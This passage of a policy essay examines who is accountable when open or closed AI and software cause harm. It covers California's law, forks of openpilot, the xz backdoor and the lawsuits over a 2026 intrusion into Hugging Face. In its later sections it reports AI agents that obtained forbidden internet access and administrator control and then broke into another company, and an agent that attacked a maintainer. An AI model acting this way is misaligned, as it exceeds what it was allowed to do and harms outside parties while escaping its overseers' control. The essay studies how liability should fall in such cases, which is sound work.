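The United States has no general federal law that makes a developer responsible for downloaded copies of its model. The closest state law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. All of these developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

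The duties arise mainly when the developer releases the model, and publishing the weights counts as a release. The developer doesn't have to track, correct or disable downloaded copies. It might have to report a disaster that one of them caused, but the law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The triage patient's injury would fall far short of that. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation.

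California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have extended the original developer's responsibility further than European law does. The developer would have had to take reasonable care over modified versions of its model. If someone else used enough computing power to fine-tune the model, that person would have become responsible instead. Critics argued that no developer could foresee what strangers would do with a published model.

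An injured American patient would therefore depend on state tort law. She could sue the company that sold the triage tool and perhaps the hospital. A claim against the lab would be harder because strict liability generally applies to commercial sellers, and a seller can often avoid it if somebody substantially changed the product after the sale. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot to go ahead, but a company ran that service for its own users, so the court didn't have to consider a model that a lab gave away and a stranger retrained.

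## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the cases on the five questions about who can change a system, who can stop it and who answers for it. Insulin dosing has two rows because patients can get much the same algorithm by building an app themselves or by using a cleared pump. The last two columns are simplified because the answers vary by country.

| | Can change it | Can stop a running copy | An investigator can name | Must report and correct | Pays |
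|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot | comma.ai; anyone in a fork | The driver | comma.ai; fork developers less reliably | comma.ai for its own product; unsettled for forks | Driver or insurer; comma.ai if a claimant proves a defect |
| Insulin dosing, home-built | Volunteers; each user in her own build | The user | The user; many volunteers | Nobody | Usually the user |
| Insulin dosing, cleared | The manufacturer, with FDA review of major changes | The user; the manufacturer through a recall | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, if a claimant proves her case |
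| Certified vehicle software | The vendor, for the certified version | Carmaker or bus operator; an authority can suspend a bus permit | Vendor, carmaker, operator | Carmaker or operator; the vendor under contract | Carmaker, operator or insurer |
| xz | Its two maintainers, one of them an impostor | Whoever runs the machine | Lasse Collin, but not "Jia Tan" | Nobody in the project; commercial vendors in the EU | Whoever suffers the loss |
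| Inspect | Maintainers approved by the UK government account | Each evaluator | AISI and the evaluator | Nobody by law; the evaluator if a contract requires it | Probably nobody for a wrong score |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI officially; anyone in a copy | Whoever runs it; a cloud host for its customers | OpenAI; modifiers less reliably | Nobody, for most copies | A company that sells a product built on it; otherwise often the victim |
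| OpenClaw | Maintainers; each operator in their own copy | The operator; model providers and hosts can cut off access | The foundation; the operator only sometimes | The foundation perhaps, as an EU steward | The operator, if anyone can find them |

Home-built Loop and the twiist pump come close to a controlled comparison. Loop's users can edit the algorithm and twiist's can't, but only twiist's users have a company that must investigate their complaints. In most of these cases, people who can freely change a system have nobody else to hold responsible for it, though a few cases chosen for their interest can't establish a general rule.

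Whoever runs a copy of the software can stop it under any licence. This protects a Loop user, who is wearing the pump, much better than it protects a passenger in somebody else's car. Knowing a developer's name doesn't create a duty to users. Collin, for example, was easy to identify as xz's maintainer but owed its users nothing.

### From inspection to a remedy

To hold somebody accountable for a system, an injured outsider needs evidence of what the system did, the skill to interpret it, a party to address, and the power to compel a remedy. Supporters of openness often reason that being able to inspect the system is enough.

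If she fails at one step, success at the others may not help her. Suppose her chances at the four steps are 80, 60, 50 and 40 per cent (invented figures). Her overall chance is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.10.

Publishing everything would raise the 80 per cent to 100, but her overall chance only to 12 per cent. If she could always find a responsible party, her overall chance would rise to 19 per cent. In practice the steps affect one another, because a court that can compel a remedy can usually also order a defendant to hand over evidence.

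In several cases, the code was public but the evidence had gaps. Investigators of the openpilot crashes could read the repository but still had to find out which fork each car was running. Readers of xz's repository could not see the instructions that Tan had put in the release package. MJ Rathbun's posts were public, but the operator's messages to the agent, which might show who decided on the attack, were not. Red Hat shares its safety documents only with customers, so outsiders can easily find the company but lack evidence.

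With gpt-oss, the main obstacle is skill, since nobody can find a fault by reading the weights. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the harmless example of a model's frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in its training text. Outsiders without that text can only guess, and they would have the same problem tracing the origin of a dangerous behavior.

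In the xz and OpenClaw cases, outsiders had plenty of evidence but couldn't identify the person responsible. Researchers reconstructed more than two years of Tan's activity without learning who Tan was.

Patients who use home-built insulin software can read the code, understand it and write to the volunteers, but they can't compel a remedy. NHTSA has power over comma.ai, but its power over someone who gives away a fork of the company's software is uncertain.

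The CORE-Bench correction is an exception to the argument. Nobody could force the Princeton team to change its scores, but it checked Nicholas Carlini's findings within three days and corrected the scores. Researchers care about their reputations, and correcting a score takes little effort. Goodwill is less dependable when the remedy is compensation for a permanent injury.

Accountability can also work when little of the evidence is public. Nagano's public safety commission can suspend the permit for TIER IV's bus whether or not residents have seen the safety case.

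### The right to fork and the right to an answer

For people who use the software themselves, forking is a good answer to a bad decision. For example, a Loop user who wants a different algorithm can write one.

The right to fork is weaker for open-weight models. Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody can truly fork a model without its training data, because training discards information that cannot be recovered from the weights. They use "fork" more strictly than most people do. In practice, OpenAI has no control over a fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss. But a business that finds a flaw rooted in the original training may have to ask OpenAI to fix it, just as a customer of a closed model would.

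The right to fork doesn't help someone who is harmed by another person's copy. Scott Shambaugh could have forked OpenClaw on the day of the attack, and the agent, MJ Rathbun, would have carried on as before. The agent's operator, by contrast, could have forked matplotlib, added the rejected change and used that version without bothering anyone.

Forks can make it harder for a third party to get a safety change adopted everywhere. Suppose a cyclist persuades comma.ai to make openpilot leave more room for bicycles. She would then have to persuade the maintainers of FrogPilot, sunnypilot and every other fork. If one company controlled all the copies, it could make the change in every one, but she would have no alternative if it refused. With open code, a sympathetic developer could at least build the safer version and show that it works.

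To contest a decision, an affected person needs somewhere to send a complaint, someone with authority to act on it, a deadline for the reply, and an appeal to an independent party. A public issue tracker provides the first. Carlini got a quick answer, but he was an expert who worked for the company whose model was being scored. People without his standing mostly have to go through a public authority. A consumer complaint helped bring the openpilot crashes to NHTSA's attention, and a patient in Europe will be able to demand an explanation from a hospital that uses high-risk AI. Authorities can act on such complaints because the company or hospital is identifiable, but they can do much less about an agent whose operator is unknown.

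### Does responsibility follow control?

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web-publishing software Drupal, argues that model developers should answer for testing and release, and distributors for the origin and integrity of files. He would hold companies that build products responsible for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He applies the same reasoning to Drupal, where someone who runs a fraudulent website is responsible for the fraud, and the security team is responsible for how it handles reported vulnerabilities.

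The rule works well for OpenClaw because it separates the maintainers' choice of default settings from the operator's failure to supervise an agent. It is harder to apply when control is shared, brief or anonymous.

#### Shared control

In the Louisiana crash, comma.ai may have trained the driving model, FrogPilot's maintainers chose what to ship, and the driver was supposed to watch the road. Buytaert accepts that several people may be responsible for one incident, but his rule doesn't cover how a court should divide the damages or whether the victims' families must sue everyone responsible. In some places the law solves this by letting a victim collect the full amount from any responsible defendant, who can then claim a share from the others.

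People may also have control in theory but little chance to use it. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes a therapist who supervises several chatbots and takes over when one produces an alarming answer. She gets the blame for failures she had no realistic chance to prevent. The paper makes the same point about drivers, whose attention fades as they come to trust the automation. An openpilot driver can always brake, but she may have about a second to notice that the car hasn't. Control should therefore mean a realistic opportunity to prevent the harm, with enough time and information to use it. By that standard, Collin had little control over what Tan put into the packages, although he was formally in charge of xz.

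#### Brief control

OpenAI had full control of gpt-oss until it published the weights, and almost none over the copies afterwards. Courts should look at what each party controlled when it made its decision, because if they looked only at control at the time of the injury, any developer could shed its responsibility by publishing its model. Buytaert takes this view, noting that a release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control.

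He would still let a government block a release only if the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and a ban would meaningfully reduce that danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model was dangerous enough to meet the first condition. If a release didn't meet both conditions, the developer would answer for what it knew or should have found out beforehand. This seems fair to developers, but it doesn't cover cases where someone makes the model dangerous using a method invented two years after its release.

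#### Anonymous control

The rule correctly makes MJ Rathbun's operator responsible, but that doesn't help when nobody knows who the operator is. One remedy is to turn to the next party that could have helped, in this case GitHub. If GitHub were liable for everything an anonymous agent publishes, it would probably demand identity documents from all its users. A narrower duty would better match what GitHub can control. GitHub would have to keep a working contact for the operator of every automated account, pass on complaints, and suspend accounts whose operators don't reply.

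### Accountability along the supply chain

Other proposals assign duties before anything goes wrong. Percy and d'Avila Garcez want each layer of the supply chain to answer for its own contribution. Model developers would supply documentation and test results that their customers could rely on under contract, and independent auditors would check the claims. Insurers and investors could press for better practice, and everyone would keep monitoring results after release. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, similarly argues that British regulators should require that information and redress can pass both up and down the chain, because the small firm that deals with the public may be unable to fix a fault in somebody else's model.

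The arrangements for certified vehicle software already look much like this. Red Hat states its assumptions, the carmaker checks them, and contracts determine who does what. Settling responsibilities in advance is clearer than arguing after a crash about who had control.

A company that downloads gpt-oss for free has no such contract with OpenAI. Percy and d'Avila Garcez suggest that procurement rules and platform policies could fill such gaps. A hospital could refuse to buy products built on undocumented models, but that wouldn't affect someone running a model on their own laptop. Misplaced trust can also pass down a supply chain. Linux distributions accepted xz's release package because its signature was genuine, and their users trusted the distributions.

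Dividing responsibility can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a fault carries an expected loss of €100,000, shared equally by five parties, and any one of them could fix it for €30,000. Each would save only €20,000 by paying for the repair, so none has a financial reason to do it alone, even though it costs less than the total loss. A party that had to bear the full €100,000 would make the repair. The five could agree to share the cost, but volunteers and companies that have never met may not manage to.

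This is a reason to give the injured person one defendant who is liable for everything, as the EU does with companies that sell finished products. Such a company can use contracts to recover money and demand evidence from its suppliers, unless they gave it the software for free.

### Closed providers also disclaim and withhold

Defenders of openness reply, with good reason, that closed providers do the same things. OpenAI's American consumer terms, for example, have for years supplied its services "as is" and capped its liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. Large customers may negotiate better terms, but most users are choosing between two products without a meaningful warranty, and only the open one lets them look inside. Nobel and colleagues add that closed companies decide who may test their models and often keep the findings to themselves, so outsiders have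 to take the companies' word.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the complaint about evidence. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out that nearly everything the public knows comes from a few sources: OpenAI's report, a conference talk by its staff, Hugging Face's account, and a review by METR and Redwood Research. The reviewers did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the intrusion went. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI. The lawsuit alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but made only 27 cases public, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese article in Sài Gòn Giải Phóng that relays NBC News. IBTimes UK's *California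 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks.

The reply shows that keeping a system closed doesn't make anyone accountable, but not that an open system does better when its operator is unknown. Bonta could subpoena OpenAI, and the figure of 80 apparently came out of his investigation, but nobody has had an address for sending a subpoena to Jia Tan.

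### Who broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, before it knew who was responsible. Its investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events without identifying the model behind them, according to Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reports that they could say only that the attacker seemed to be using an automated framework of a kind common in security research. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents behind the breach were its own and said it had learned of the breach only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

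The case was solved because OpenAI had records of its own tests, checked them and admitted what it found. If a stranger had run an open-weight model from a rented computer, Hugging Face's investigators might have got no further than they did, and there would have been no company to come forward. But OpenAI could have kept quiet, and the fact that its models were closed did not help the victim identify them.

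#### Why fault is hard to prove

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a company exercise, OpenAI would have been liable. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains that this rule doesn't extend to software, because an AI system isn't a legal person and owes nobody a duty. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were careless, and to do that it would have to establish what reasonable care means when testing such a model. That would be difficult because developers can't yet verify that a model will behave, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. A criminal case looks harder still, because prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness, according to Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

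American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its cost *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose pausing the tests would have cost OpenAI $500,000 and a break-in would have cost other people $10 million. Continuing the tests would then have been careless if the chance of a break-in was above 5 per cent. But it is hard to show what probability the staff should have assigned to a break-in at the time.

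Weil wrote in July that OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless. Later disclosures weaken that judgement. Nguyen and colleagues use the company's own accounts to trace warnings back to 26 May, when a team noticed an agent getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff decided that an alert didn't require them to stop the tests. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system, and on 7 July they resumed the work after partial repairs. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI can truthfully say that it didn't know about the attack while conceding that it knew its agents were breaking rules. A jury would still have to decide whether a break-in at another company was a foreseeable result. Calo expects foreseeability to be easier to prove after the next incident, because this one has already happened.

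Weil would avoid the problem by making developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable, as the law already does for people who use explosives or keep wild animals. He also supports bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make the developer pay when an AI system does something that would be wrongful if a person did it, provided no user or intermediary intended the conduct or was careless. The bills would help Hugging Face, but they would probably not have helped Shambaugh, even if the attack on him had been grounds for a claim. MJ Rathbun's operator was arguably careless, so the model's developer would escape liability and the operator would still be missing.

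#### The lawsuits

California bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously (Civil Code section 1714.46, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The wording seems broad enough to cover a volunteer who fine-tunes an open model or a person who runs OpenClaw. But the claimant must still find the defendant and prove the rest of the case.

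Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI over the hack, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued on 29 September. The group told reporters that, as far as it knew, no AI had hacked its own systems. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group is relying on the state's unfair competition law and wants an order to stop further break-ins. That law normally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, so the group may struggle to show that it is entitled to sue. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

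A state attorney general doesn't need to have lost anything. Bonta sued on 16 November, claiming unfair competition and a public nuisance, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. He is asking for penalties of $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation, the total would be

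80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000,

a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, and Bonta's other requests, for changes in the company's practices and the surrender of profits, could cost it far more. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

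#### What a named company adds

Once OpenAI had identified itself, others could make demands of it. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its records of the intrusion. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar it from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. If a court grants such an order, there is a company that must carry it out and that the court can punish if it doesn't.

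None of this guarantees that OpenAI will disclose everything, that a court will find it at fault, or that the victim will want to sue. Knowing who is responsible also doesn't guarantee that they can pay for the damage. OpenAI could afford to cover Hugging Face's losses, but Weil points out that if the agents had attacked critical infrastructure, the damage could have exceeded everything the company owned. He would require developers to carry liability insurance, starting when they use a model internally, but he accepts that some risks are too large to insure.
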